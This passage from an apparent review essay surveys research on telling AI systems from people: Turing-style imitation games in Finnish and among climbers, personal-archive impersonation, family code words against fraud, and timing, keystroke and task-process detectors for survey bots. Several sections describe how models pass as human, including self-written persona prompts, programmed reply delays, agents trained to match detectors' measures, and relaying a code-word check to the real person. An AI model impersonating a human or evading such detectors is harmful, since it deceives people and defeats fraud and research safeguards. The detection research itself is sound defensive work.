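The people in Wang and colleagues' study had agreed to solve puzzles and knew they had to answer within seconds. Someone sent the same puzzle mid-conversation may ignore it, ask what is going on, give a wrong answer for fun or leave. A tester who accepts only the correct answer would count anyone who reacted in these ways as a machine. An override message invites jokes even more openly, and in "Human or Not?" many people pretended to be bots without being asked.

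Judges also often doubt real people when nobody is behaving oddly. When Zhang and colleagues showed judges conversations between two humans, the judges labelled them human only 64% of the time. Judges this suspicious may take any awkward reply to a strange question as confirmation that they are talking to a machine.

Some people would be mistaken for machines more often than others. Spelling puzzles, for example, are harder for people with dyslexia and for those writing in a second language. French avoided part of this problem by assuming that the interrogator, the human witness and the people in the poll all came from the same culture, which nobody can assume on an open forum. One of his questions was whether "Flugly" would be a good name for a bank accountant in a film with W. C. Fields, an American comedian who died in 1946. French and Labiouse thought people would answer by imagining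 how Fields would pronounce the name. Many people today have never heard his voice, while any large language model was trained on a good deal of text about him.

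## Questions about shared culture and shared knowledge

French's question about W. C. Fields works only if the interrogator and the human witness know the same old films. Someone who suspects that a stranger is a machine might ask a similar question about local slang or a regional dish, on the theory that members of a group know things that outsiders get wrong. Sociologists tested this theory on human outsiders years before language models could take part.

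### Outsiders who pass as members

In the late 1980s Harry Collins, a sociologist now at Cardiff University, tried to show that women are better than men at detecting men who pretend to be women. He failed, and in *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) blame this partly on a crude experimental design. From 2004 they used similar imitation games to study interactional expertise, their term for the ability to talk about a practice as practitioners do without being able to practise it. For example, a sports coach who has never played the sport may have this ability.

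These imitation games are three-party tests with a human outsider in the machine's place. *The Modified Imitation Game* describes two versions that studied blindness. In one, a blind interrogator exchanged text messages with a blind person and a sighted person pretending to be blind. The other reversed the roles. Collins (2016) reports in *Studies of Expertise and Experience* that blind people passed as sighted 86% of the time, while sighted people passed as blind only 13% of the time. Blind people spend their lives listening to sighted people talk about what they see, whereas most sighted people seldom talk with anyone who is blind.

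Collins also took a test himself. He had spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves, but had never done any of their work. A physicist in the field emailed seven technical questions to him and to another physicist, and nine more physicists read both sets of answers. Seven couldn't tell which were Collins's, and the other two thought he was the physicist. But the rules banned mathematics, nobody asked personal questions such as who his PhD supervisor was, and the researchers edited out obvious signs of style, all of which helped him.

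Collins and Evans also propose a bolder hypothesis, that a person who has absorbed enough of a group's talk can match its members in any test that uses only language. For example, someone who has been blind and in a wheelchair from birth could learn to discuss tennis as well as a lifelong player just by spending enough time talking with players. Collins and Evans accept that this may be wrong, and now think some conditions present from birth could affect brain development and so limit what a person can learn this way.

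If talk is enough for a person, it might also be enough for a language model, which has read more conversation than anyone could hear in a lifetime. Collins didn't expect this. He had long argued that computers can't be intelligent because they can't grow up in a society, and in 2016 he still called fluent speech by computers "a distant dream".

### The Finnish Turing test

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, used this kind of game to test a language model in Finnish. They preregistered the prediction that people would identify the machine more often than chance, and had four reasons for it. Language models are trained on much less Finnish than English. Everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the formal written language, which may dominate the text available online. Finns use AI a lot, so they might recognize its style. And in earlier imitation games,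 even Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as members of the Finnish majority.

In May 2026, 36 people completed the experiment online. Each was an interrogator and a witness at the same time, switching between the roles on one screen. The interrogator wrote a question, which went to another participant and to ChatGPT 5.2. After seeing both answers together, the interrogator chose which answer came from the human, rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and gave a reason. After at least three rounds, they gave a final verdict. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes, with about five rounds on average.

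Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and had it write its own persona prompt, with instructions that would make a language model a credible imitator. The persona was a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35, typing quickly on a phone. The instructions were to use incomplete sentences, small hesitations and occasional inconsistency, and to avoid lists, textbook structure and constant friendly agreement. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer.

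At San Diego, people had to write the character for the models, but by 2026 a model could write one on request. The Finnish study did not test the model without the prompt, so it does not show how much the prompt helped.

Segersven and Henttonen scored the verdicts with the identification ratio, a standard measure in sociological imitation games:

identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) ÷ (correct + incorrect + undecided)

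A verdict counts as undecided if the interrogator gave it the lowest confidence rating. The ratio is 1 if every verdict is correct, −1 if every verdict is wrong, and 0 if right and wrong verdicts balance, as they would with guessing. If no verdict is undecided, the ratio equals twice the interrogator accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 75% gives a ratio of 0.5.

Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct (47%), 16 were wrong (44%) and 3 were undecided (8%). The ratio is (17 − 16) ÷ 36, or about 0.03. Of the 178 verdicts after individual rounds, 66 were correct, 70 were wrong and 42 were undecided, which gives a ratio of (66 − 70) ÷ 178, or about −0.02. Neither ratio differs significantly from zero, so the model passed by the standard the researchers had set in advance.

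That standard is easier to meet in a small study. With 36 games, the margin of error on the final ratio is about 0.33 either way, so the true value could be as high as 0.36, which corresponds to an accuracy of 68%. The experiment also didn't include a weak machine such as ELIZA to check whether the interrogators could recognize an obvious machine. The result is good evidence that Finnish did not make the model easy to catch, but weaker evidence that people could not tell it from a human at all.

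### Why colloquial Finnish misled people

Segersven and Henttonen sorted the 178 rounds by the main evidence behind each verdict.

| Evidence the interrogator relied on | Rounds | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Displays of a personal self: memories, feelings, tastes | 73 | +0.14 |
| Language: slang, grammar, typing errors | 58 | −0.35 |
| Known or supposed weaknesses of language models | 24 | +0.29 |
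| Situated experience: access to the physical world | 14 | 0.00 |
| Earlier turns: consistency with previous answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Participants did worst when they judged by language, and the difference between those 58 rounds and the other 120 was statistically significant (p < .001). Half of the participants began with language. The language rounds produced about 20 more wrong verdicts than right ones (a ratio of −0.35), while the other rounds produced about 16 more right than wrong (+0.13). Participants therefore did slightly better than guessing when they judged by something other than language, but their mistakes about language cancelled this out.

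The highest ratio in the table, for weaknesses of language models, comes from only 24 rounds. Its p-value of .059 is just above the usual significance threshold of .05. Segersven and Henttonen call the result a trend in their text but significant in one of their tables. The smaller advantage for displays of a personal self is narrowly significant (p = .043).

One interrogator asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. The first witness said not to stress so much about what others think, and added that things don't always work out straight away. The second recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The interrogator judged the first to be human because the answer lacked a comma and used *mee*, a spoken form of the verb *menee* ("goes"). Segersven and Henttonen use this exchange to show how interrogators could overlook an answer's content and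 judge its wording instead.

Sixteen participants mentioned colloquial language as a reason, in 23 rounds, and always took it as a sign of a human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times. The model could write colloquial Finnish and was prompted to write casually, but these participants seem to have assumed that a machine would know only formal Finnish. The human witnesses had no such instruction, and many evidently wrote more formally than the model. Treating colloquial Finnish as a sign of a machine would have worked very well in those rounds, but it could fail with a different prompt.

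In games between humans, language has consistently been the most accurate evidence because outsiders struggle to reproduce a group's way of speaking. Judging by language failed here because the model had little trouble imitating that way of speaking. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that insiders need realistic ideas about what AI can do as well as knowledge of their own culture. Participants' confidence was not much of a guide to their accuracy either, since those who had relied at least once on displays of a personal self, one of the better kinds of evidence, were less confident in their final verdicts.

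The categories are somewhat uncertain. The two researchers classified 69 of the 178 rounds differently and settled them by discussion. Their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). They classified each round mainly by the interrogator's reason for the verdict. For example, the round with the question about a ten-year-old self counts as a judgment about language, even though the question invites a personal answer. The table is therefore a better guide to which evidence to trust than to which questions to ask. As at San Diego, people chose their own approach, so the better results may partly reflect better interrogators.

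Matching the length of the human's answer may also have helped the model. Segersven and Henttonen did this to remove an artificial clue, but a bot on a forum would not usually know how long a particular human's reply would be.

### Climbers and their fears

Questions from a narrower group might work better than those from a whole nation. Segersven and Arminen (2025), in *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, ran a pilot test in which rock climbers asked whatever they thought would distinguish a fellow climber from ChatGPT-4. The model passed in several areas of conversation. It used the right slang and facts but did not talk convincingly about bodily experience, such as fear on the rock or the discipline of training.

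This seems to support French's view that a machine without a body will eventually give itself away. But the interrogators at San Diego did poorly when they asked about human experiences, and those in Finland did no better when they relied on evidence of situated experience, though they did so in only 14 rounds. The results may differ because many people write about love and the wind, while far fewer describe what a climber thinks halfway up a cliff. Climbers can also judge such a description, whereas someone who doesn't climb might accept any vivid account of sweaty palms.

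The pilot can't show whether the model failed because it had never climbed or because it had learned too little from climbers' talk. Collins and Evans describe the same difficulty with people. To disprove their hypothesis, a researcher would have to show that someone failed despite having had every opportunity to learn the group's language. ChatGPT-4 is also an old model, and a newer one that has read more accounts of frightened climbers might do better.

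### Did common ground help the San Diego students?

The San Diego students' higher accuracy seems to be better evidence that shared culture helps, since they were questioning fellow students. Jones and Bergen mention campus lunch spots and the latest slang as things the students could have tested. UC San Diego said only that common ground was "possibly" the reason.

The students' advantage extended to nearly every type of message, and was largest for logic and maths and for current events. Online workers could ask about these topics too, since neither requires knowledge of the campus. If common ground explained the difference, the advantage should have been concentrated in questions about things the students shared. The students also did somewhat better against ELIZA, which people can recognize without local knowledge, although that difference could be chance. General attention or skill could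 explain all of these results.

The pattern does not rule out an effect of common ground. A student might recognize another student's tone in the answer to any question, even an arithmetic one. To separate this effect from the difference in age between the groups, researchers could randomly assign students to question witnesses from their own university or from another one. They would use the same model in both cases, with a prompt suited to each campus. If common ground helps, students should do better with witnesses from their own university.

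Whatever its size, the advantage was not enough for the students to reliably tell GPT-4.5 with its persona from a human. The model's prompt already covered their psychology classes, and one more sentence could have added the lunch spots.

### From public culture to private memories

A model's training data probably includes the slang of a country or a sport. Local facts may be missing, but anyone who knows them can put them in a prompt. Knowledge that more people share is more useful for questioning strangers, but it is also easier for someone to give to a model.

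Memories shared by two people are harder to obtain. The personal imitation game of Wellyanto and colleagues suggests that even close friends can't reliably recognize each other without such memories. Before testing their machine, they had ten groups of three people who knew one another well play the game. One person questioned the other two, one of whom pretended to be the other. The interrogators correctly told the two apart in 17 of 30 rounds (57%), which is statistically no different from guessing.

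Participants risked losing their prize money if they asked personal questions unrelated to the set topic, so they had to rely mainly on style, personality and the occasional biographical detail. Closeness seemed to help both impostors and interrogators, which makes sense because a close friend is better placed both to impersonate someone and to recognize an impostor. In the most closely knit group, the interrogators were wrong every time, and in the next two they were right every time. However, this is only a pattern among ten small groups.

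A question about a shared memory would normally expose an impostor at once, but the impostor may have records of that memory. The machine in the study drew on 434,085 messages from one researcher's conversations between 2013 and 2024. Each time a new message arrived, software searched this archive for the 50 passages closest in meaning to the current chat and added them to the prompt. If a friend had asked what the researcher gave them for their birthday, the search would probably have found old messages about birthdays and presents, and a single message like "thanks for the scarf!" could have supplied the answer.

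The danger extends beyond researchers who build such systems. Other people wrote roughly 61% of the messages in the archive, so a person's private memories may also be on the phones of everyone they write to. Wellyanto and colleagues removed names and sensitive conversations before using the archive, but a thief probably wouldn't. The team also notes that commercial AI assistants can now connect to personal message archives.

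### Agreed code words

A code word is private knowledge that people create to identify one another. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) warns that criminals can imitate a relative's voice and ask for money in an invented emergency. It advises families to agree on a secret word or phrase in advance. *Deepfake Media Scams* (2025), a leaflet from the American Bankers Association Foundation, gives the same advice. Stay Safe Online explains that someone who receives an urgent call or message can then ask for the word before doing anything else.

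Suppose Maya gets a message signed by her brother Tom, saying he has had an accident and needs money, and that nine in ten such messages come from impostors. She could ask where they went on holiday the year he broke his arm. Suppose 90% of real brothers remember correctly, and half of the impostors also get it right because they found an old post or message or guessed well.

She could instead ask for a two-word code that the family picked at random from a list of 2,000 words. There are four million ordered pairs, so an impostor with one guess has almost no chance. Suppose 95% of real brothers remember the code, even in an emergency.

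| Question | Impostors who answer correctly | Real brothers who answer correctly | Chance that a correct answer came from an impostor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday memory | 50% | 90% | 83% |
| Code, if it never leaks | 1 in 4 million | 95% | about 1 in 400,000 |
| Code, if 1% of impostors have it | 1% | 95% | 9% |

Of 1,000 messages, 900 would come from impostors and 100 from real brothers. With the holiday question, 450 impostors and 90 brothers would answer correctly, so a correct answer should not reassure Maya much. A correct code is excellent evidence as long as the code stays secret, but even a small leak weakens it. In the last row, where one impostor in a hundred has obtained the code, 9 impostors and 95 brothers would answer correctly. The risk of a leak then matters far more than the risk of a lucky guess, so making the code longer would not help.

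A code of two random words works better than a question about a holiday because the holiday leaves traces in photographs, posts and other people's memories, while the words have no connection to anything else in Tom's life. The code loses this advantage if the family uses its dog's name. A wrong answer is weaker evidence than a right one, since Tom may be frightened and forget the code. Maya could then hang up and call the number she already has for him. The FBI similarly recommends hanging up on callers who claim to be from a bank, then looking up the bank's number and calling it.

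A correct code shows that the sender has the secret, but not that the sender is human. Tom could have given the code to an AI assistant that answers his messages, or he could be typing under someone else's orders. An impostor can also relay the request for the code to the real Tom, much as programs send CAPTCHAs to paid workers. While chatting with Maya as Tom, the impostor could message Tom as Maya, ask for the code and pass on his reply.

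Codes can leak in more ordinary ways too. If the family agrees on one in a group chat, it stays in everyone's message history, where a search for "code word" would find it. A relative may tell a friend, or someone may overhear it when Tom uses it on the phone. Families can reduce these risks by agreeing on the code in person, keeping it out of their messages and changing it after use. The cryptographic proofs behind personhood credentials avoid part of the problem, because they never reveal the secret key.

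None of this helps with strangers, because people have to agree on a secret before they can ask for it. Strangers could agree on a code in their first chat and use it later to check that they were talking to the same partner, but that partner may have been a machine from the start.

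## Reply time and typing rhythm

Someone chatting with a stranger can't ask about a shared secret, but can notice how long each reply takes. A person usually takes longer to answer a hard question than an easy one, while a language model may answer both at the same speed. A model can also produce text faster than anyone can type. At 40 words a minute, a person needs three minutes to type a 120-word reply, not counting time to think. People also mistype and delete as they write, whereas a program can insert a finished answer all at once.

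A chat partner can see when a reply arrives but usually not how it was written, because most chat programs send a message only when it is complete. An operator can also disguise a machine's speed by making it wait before sending. A website can observe more, because code on its pages can log key presses, deletions and mouse movements on the visitor's device.

### French's priming experiment

The first test French proposed in 1990, before "Flugblogs", used reaction times. It relies on associative priming, the tendency to recognize a word faster when a related word came just before it. For example, people recognize "butter" faster after "bread" than after an unrelated word. Psychologists measure this with a lexical decision task, in which participants decide as quickly as they can whether a string of letters is a real word. The online textbook page *Priming Effects* describes a 1973 experiment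 by Schvaneveldt and Meyer in which people were about 85 milliseconds faster with closely associated pairs.

French proposed the same procedure as for his rating questions, with recognition times in place of ratings. The day before the Turing test, the interrogator would give a set of words and non-words to a sample of people and record their average times. During the test, she would judge the witness whose times were closer to those averages to be the human. French thought a machine would fail because it would have to know how strongly each concept brings every other to mind. A programmer could enter the steps of baking a cake, for example, but the strength of the links between those steps depends on the order in which people carry them out.

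In a text-only test, however, the interrogator can't observe recognition itself, only when an answer arrives. A program could estimate how long a person would take and wait that long, but French doubted that the estimates would be good enough. Language models can reproduce some of the broad patterns. In *Simulation 1*, the psychology site Crumplab had a language model make up reaction times for the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a printed word and slow down if the word spells a different colour. The expected slowdown appeared in 22 of 23 simulated participants. But the Stroop effect is famous, and French's test would require the right pattern for a fresh list of words.

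The priming effect is also small compared with the delays on an ordinary internet connection. Suppose a witness's recognition times have a standard deviation of 150 milliseconds, and the interrogator uses 40 related and 40 unrelated pairs. The margin of error on the difference is about 66 milliseconds, so she could detect an effect of 85 milliseconds. If the network adds random delays with a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds, the combined standard deviation is 250 milliseconds, and the margin of error rises to about 110. She would need about 110 pairs of each kind to regain the original precision. A constant delay would not affect the result, because it cancels out when she compares the two kinds of pair.

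Timing responses on the witness's own device would avoid most of the network problem, but the interrogator would then have to trust a device the witness controls. A decade later, French (2000) argued in *Peeking behind the screen* that questions in the standard text test could reveal the same associations without timing the responses.

### Programmed delays at San Diego

Turing had his witness pause for about 30 seconds over a sum, and the San Diego tests also slowed their machines down. In the experiments that Jones and Bergen reported in 2025, software calculated each delay with this formula:

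delay = 1 second + about 0.3 seconds per character of the reply + about 0.03 seconds per character of the message received + a random "thinking" time

At five characters per word, this corresponds to typing 40 words a minute and reading 400. If an interrogator sends a 50-character question and the model writes a 25-character reply, typing adds 7.5 seconds and reading adds 1.5. With the fixed second, the delay is about 10 seconds, not counting any thinking time.

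The thinking time comes from a gamma distribution, which produces mostly moderate waits and a few long ones. The preprint gives the distribution's second parameter as 0.25 without labelling it as a scale or a rate. If it is a scale, the thinking time averages about 0.6 seconds and the reply in the example arrives after roughly 11 seconds. If it is a rate, the thinking time averages 10 seconds and the reply arrives after about 20. A person typing could plausibly take either amount of time.

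The website removed other clues too. A typing animation started automatically for both human and machine witnesses, so it did not reveal whether anyone was typing. The site also blocked pasting.

The formula ignores a question's difficulty, which left interrogators one possible clue. If the model answered both "what's 7 times 8?" and "what's 78 times 94?", the second answer would take only about 0.7 seconds longer on average, because the question and answer are each two characters longer. Most people would need much more time for the second multiplication. But the random thinking time would make this difference harder to notice, and the clue would disappear if the model's persona led it to say "no idea".

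Some interrogators mentioned response timing when they explained their verdicts. Jones and Bergen count it among reasons about the flow of the conversation, which made up 23% of all reasons, so timing alone accounts for less than that. Impressions of timing misled two confident interrogators in the 2024 test.

The San Diego win rates are for machines with programmed delays, so they do not show how many more interrogators would have caught a model that answered instantly. A slow reply is weak evidence of a person because a delay is easy to add. A long reply that arrives within seconds is better evidence of a machine, as with some AI intruders on computer networks, but a person may have pasted it.

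### Keystrokes, pasting and mouse clicks

Keystroke dynamics is the study of typing rhythm, such as how long someone holds each key and pauses between keys. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin asked 250 online workers about drones and privacy for *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), while the survey page logged their keystrokes, pasting, clicks and switches to other browser tabs. They found pasting much more informative than typing rhythm as evidence of AI use. Nobody knew for certain which respondents had used AI, so the study can't give a true detection rate or false-alarm rate.

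Xu and Malkin read the answers alongside the logs and worked out a rule that flagged people who both copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, people who pasted at least once for every open-ended question, and people who said they had used AI. The rule flagged 46 of the 199 respondents who were free to paste. Flagging any copying or pasting would have caught 31% of respondents, including people who had copied a single unfamiliar term to look it up.

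Most of the other signals added little:

- **Typing rhythm.** Xu and Malkin found nothing suspicious in the keystroke timings.
- **Mouse clicks.** Suspected AI users clicked 72 times on average and everyone else 69 times.
- **Completion time.** Suspected AI users were slower, with a median of 607 seconds against 372, although the difference was not statistically significant. A check for people who finish too quickly would have missed most of them.
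- **Tab switches.** Suspected AI users switched tabs significantly more often. Flagging everyone with at least as many switches as there were open-ended questions agreed with the main rule 80% of the time. But a rule that flagged nobody would have agreed 77% of the time, since only 46 of the 199 were under suspicion.

All this concerns people who transfer text from a chatbot to a form. A browser agent, which operates the page itself, leaves different traces. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin ran each of three commercial agents on their survey 90 times. Perplexity's agent completed it 28 times, and the page recorded its answers as paste events. Claude's agent completed it 35 times, and its text appeared without the usual keyboard events, although the page still recorded mouse movements. Google's Gemini agent never completed the survey.

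Text entered without keystrokes is easy to flag, but the absence of keystrokes reflects how one product entered text in early 2026, and a software update could change that. Sites may also receive no keystroke data. When Xu and Malkin disabled pasting for another group of 51 respondents, 14% of the responses had none, possibly because those participants had altered or switched off the code that collected it. Measurements taken on the user's device are harder to fake than a delay in a chat, but the site does not control that device.

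### How people and agents work through a task

A site can also set a short task and record the order of the visitor's choices and clicks, instead of timing keys. In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave 30 tasks to 97 people and to three agents, running on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 50 runs each. Each task took less than a minute. The set included the Stroop task, memory for sequences and two CAPTCHAs.

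The agents' scores were statistically indistinguishable from people's on 13 of the 30 tasks. On those 13, a program given only the scores could barely separate people from agents, with an AUC of 0.55, but one given data on how they had worked through the task reached 0.88. The AUC is the chance that the program rates a randomly chosen agent as more machine-like than a randomly chosen person, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An AUC doesn't correspond to a single detection rate or false-alarm rate, because a tester can catch more agents by accepting more false alarms.

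Raw speed contributed little to this result because most of the measurements were about choices. In the picture CAPTCHAs, for example, people and agents did equally well but clicked the squares in different orders. In a card game, the program checked whether players repeated a choice after winning and changed it after losing. All 97 people came from the same recruitment site, and three of the four researchers work for a company called Proof of Human, so an independent replication would be useful.

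Rmus and colleagues also tested how well models could imitate these patterns, using three tasks that can be presented as text. Their detector classified at most 20% of runs by the ordinary agents as human, compared with 44% of runs by Centaur, a model trained on more than ten million human decisions in psychology experiments. Models trained to match the exact patterns that the detector examined did best. On average, 66% of their runs passed as human, but only 20% did on tasks they had not trained on.

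Imitation therefore worked best when the imitator knew what the test would measure. A site can make imitation harder by changing its tasks often, as long as each new task separates people from agents well enough to be useful. The agents date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently even without special training.

### Reaction-time tasks

Reaction-time tasks come closest to French's proposal, and they show a sizeable Stroop effect even in a brief test. *Pulse Focus* (2026) analysed earlier data from 466 adults and found that they were 114 milliseconds slower on average when the word and the colour conflicted. An agent that answered every item at the same speed would not show this gap.

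Today's general-purpose agents often respond more slowly than people. In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four inexpensive models complete ten psychology experiments in a web browser, across 400 sessions. The agents took up to about ten times as long as people to respond, mostly because the model had to process a picture of the screen before each response.

Fernandez and colleagues therefore ignored absolute speed and checked whether the agents slowed down in the same places as people, for instance on harder items. The agents did so in 30 of 217 testable cases (14%). But a site could not simply flag every respondent who lacks this pattern, because a person's data from a short session might not show it clearly either. The false-alarm rate is unknown because no people took the experiments on the same platform.

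An agent built for one particular experiment can do much better. *An AI agent can complete the Attention Network Test* (Huskey, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared such an agent with 796 people on a test of how cues and distractions affect reaction times. The agent's three attention scores and the skew of its reaction times were within the human range. It was still distinguishable from people because its times varied too little from one trial to the next and clustered around two values instead of one. The study tested only one agent, so it can't provide a detection rate.

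Huskey and colleagues needed repeated revisions and detailed knowledge of the experiment to build their agent, and they doubted that such agents would soon become common for complex tasks. But Özüdoğru, van der Stigchel and colleagues (2026) showed in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that they could create agents for three standard experiments by prompting alone.

Reading may provide a stronger test, because many features of a sentence affect how quickly a person reads it. In *Of Bots and Men*, Link, Özüdoğru and colleagues had readers build each sentence one word at a time by choosing which of two words could come next. People slow down at predictable points, such as the end of a sentence. An agent told to behave like a person matched the human averages for speed and accuracy, but it slowed down more than people do at the ends of sentences and lacked another slowdown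 that people show in complicated sentences.

A detector trained only on human data caught every agent, but 65% of those it flagged were people. Together with a second detector trained on both human and agent data, it caught every agent and flagged no people. When Link and colleagues told the agent to imitate people on all the measures the detectors used, the detection rate fell to 90%, still with no false alarms. These are the best figures for any of the timing tests, but Link and colleagues do not state how many people or agents they tested, and the second detector was trained on the kind of agent it was meant to catch.

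### False alarms from unusual reaction times

Early in 2026, van der Stigchel and colleagues raised a false alarm when they suggested that bots might have entered one of their own online studies, citing the distribution of reaction times and similarities from one trial to the next. *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* (Chetverikov, 2026) reanalysed the data, compared them with data from a similar task that people had done offline, and concluded that the suspicion was unfounded. Van der Stigchel and colleagues then accepted that their markers could not establish that bots were present, but maintained that such bots were possible.

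Chetverikov also warned that reviewers might begin to demand proof that a study's participants were human. But unusual timing has many innocent causes. People get distracted, and keyboards and touchscreens add delays that vary between devices.

### Dictation, disability tools and AI drafts

Measurements on the device also systematically disadvantage some people. Dictation software may insert a whole phrase without any key presses, much as Claude's agent did in the survey. People who navigate with a keyboard, a switch or an eye tracker may leave few ordinary mouse movements, and word prediction changes the rhythm of typing. Xu and Malkin discuss false alarms from people who look up words or write in another program, but not from people who dictate.

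Even if few people dictate their answers, they can outnumber the agents that a site flags. Suppose 1,000 people and 20 agents complete a survey, and the site flags every answer that appears without keystrokes. If all 20 agents enter text this way and 3% of the people dictate, the site flags 20 agents and 30 people. Discarding those answers would exclude more people than agents, and would disproportionately exclude people with certain disabilities. It would be fairer to follow the flag with a second check that does not depend on typing.

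People may also paste for innocent reasons, as some write long answers in another program and then copy them into the form. Xu and Malkin think this is uncommon and suggest asking participants not to do it. They advise against disabling paste. When they disabled it on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, 29% of the responses were low quality, with answers such as "yes" to open-ended questions.

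People who let a model draft their words are the hardest cases. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) distinguishes respondents who submit a model's answers by hand from agents that fill in the survey themselves. The respondents in the first group are human, so a test of humanness should pass them, but a researcher who wants their own opinions may have to discard their answers. Timing doesn't reliably show who wrote an answer. Retyping a model's answer produces human keystrokes, and someone who writes their own answer may paste it in after a model corrects the grammar. Xu and Malkin count both cases as AI use because they can't tell them apart.

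The wording of a reply may help reveal AI use when the typing rhythm does not. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that existing text detectors easily recognized simple AI drafting, but their performance fell towards chance when agents imitated whole respondents. For those agents, a method that combined several clues from their behaviour across the survey had an average AUC 0.14 higher than the best text detector. Researchers who want real people to answer in their own words therefore have to check the text as well as how it was entered.

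## Human and machine judges compared

Segersven and Henttonen point out that interrogators' low accuracy alone can't show whether a machine imitated people well or the interrogators judged badly. Some of their own participants clearly judged badly, since they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human and were nearly always wrong. One way to separate the two explanations is to give the same text to different kinds of judge. If any kind can reliably pick out the machine, its writing still differs from a person's, even if interrogators miss the difference.

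### GPT-5 and people explain the same stories

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, made this comparison with 3,824 people. They used the Strange Stories, a psychological test in which people read a short scene, perhaps involving a lie or a sarcastic remark, and explain what a character meant or why they did something. People and GPT models answered questions about the same eight stories. The researchers kept only correct answers, so that nobody could identify the author by a misunderstanding of the story. They then paired each model's answer with a person's, giving 119 pairs for GPT-4 and 120 for GPT-5.

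Each participant read one story and one pair of answers. Half had to pick the human's answer, and half the AI's. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each judged the pairs that included their own answers.

Zhao and colleagues report the results as sensitivity, or d′, which Jones and Bergen also used. Here it separates a judge's ability from a habit of favouring the first answer. Suppose the judges are looking for the AI's answer. Their hit rate is how often they choose the first answer when the AI wrote it, and their false-alarm rate is how often they choose the first answer when a human wrote it. Then:

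d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. If judges choose the first answer 84% of the time, whoever wrote it, their d′ is 1 − 1 = 0. If they are right 84% of the time whichever order the answers come in, they have a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, so their d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2.

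If a judge favours neither position, the share of right choices is Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the inverse of z. Many textbooks instead use d′ for the ability to judge a single text, which makes the share right in a two-choice task Φ(d′/√2). With that formula, a d′ of 0.77 would give 71% instead of 65%, but the formula does not fit how Zhao and colleagues calculated their scores.

| Judge | Task | d′ | Share right, Φ(d′/2) |
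|---|---|---|---|
| People | Find GPT-4's answer | 1.36 | 75% |
| People | Find the human answer next to GPT-4's | 1.10 | 71% |
| People | Find GPT-5's answer | 0.77 | 65% |
| People | Find the human answer next to GPT-5's | 0.27 | 55% |
| GPT-5 | Find GPT-5's answer | 2.09 | 85% |
| GPT-5 | Find the human answer next to GPT-5's | 2.01 | 84% |

The percentages for GPT-5 as a judge are too low. Zhao and colleagues calculated d′ separately for each pair of answers, from four verdicts in each order, and then averaged the results. With so few verdicts, their correction for perfect scores limits d′ to about 2.56, even for a judge that is always right. GPT-5 was probably right about 90% of the time once this limit is taken into account. The same adjustment raises the human judges' percentages only slightly.

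The researchers also trained a simple statistical model on 12 features of the answers, such as length, punctuation and typing errors. It distinguished GPT-4's answers from people's with 98.3% accuracy and GPT-5's with 92.5%. The difference between human and machine text had therefore shrunk but not disappeared. People did badly with GPT-5 mostly because they missed a difference that other judges could find.

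The statistical model had some advantages over the people. It was trained on labelled examples, and a researcher had marked some features by hand, such as needless repetition. GPT-5 had no labelled examples, so comparing it with the people is fairer, although it may have recognized its own writing more easily than another model's.

Neither model was told to write like a person. Each only explained a story, and judges could not ask them anything else. The 92.5% therefore applies to GPT-5's ordinary writing in single answers. It does not show how much of the difference would remain if the model imitated human writing well.

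### Clues that went out of date

GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, repeated themselves more and had fewer typing errors. Human judges noticed the length, which helps explain why they did fairly well at telling the two apart. GPT-5's answers were about as long as people's, and stood out for their dense punctuation and lack of typing errors. But the judges still gave considerable weight to length and made little use of these clues. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the judges had learned to recognize earlier chatbots and had not updated their idea of how an AI writes.

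People did better when they looked for the AI's answer than when they looked for the human's, even though finding one of two answers also identifies the other. Their choices followed the useful clues more closely when they looked for the AI. In the San Diego study, interrogators had to pick the human, so asking them to pick the machine might have made them slightly more accurate.

GPT-4 was a poor judge, and its accuracy depended much more than that of human judges on which answer it was asked to find. It was right about 60% of the time when asked to find the AI's answer, but only about 30% of the time when asked to find the human's. In both cases it tended to pick the longer answer, which was usually the one GPT-4 had written. It also favoured whichever answer came first.

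GPT-5 distinguished human from AI writing well but explained its choices badly. Its explanations described greater detail, readability and analytical tone as signs of an AI, while its choices treated all three as signs of a human. People's explanations matched their choices better. Someone who asks GPT-5 how it recognizes AI writing could therefore learn rules that are backwards.

People have also had modest success with texts other than these stories. In *A moral Turing test*, people read justifications for moral and other choices and guessed whether a human or a language model had written them. Their accuracy was better than chance but below 75%, and length and typing errors again influenced their guesses.

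### A persona also fools machine judges

Anyone who wants to hide a machine can tell it to drop the habits that gave GPT-5 away. The San Diego persona prompt included some such instructions: never end a sentence with a full stop, leave out apostrophes, and keep most replies under five words.

Besides GPTZero, Hager and colleagues gave their pairs of San Diego conversations to general-purpose language models.

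| Judge | Right without a persona | Right with a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Human interrogators | 69% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |

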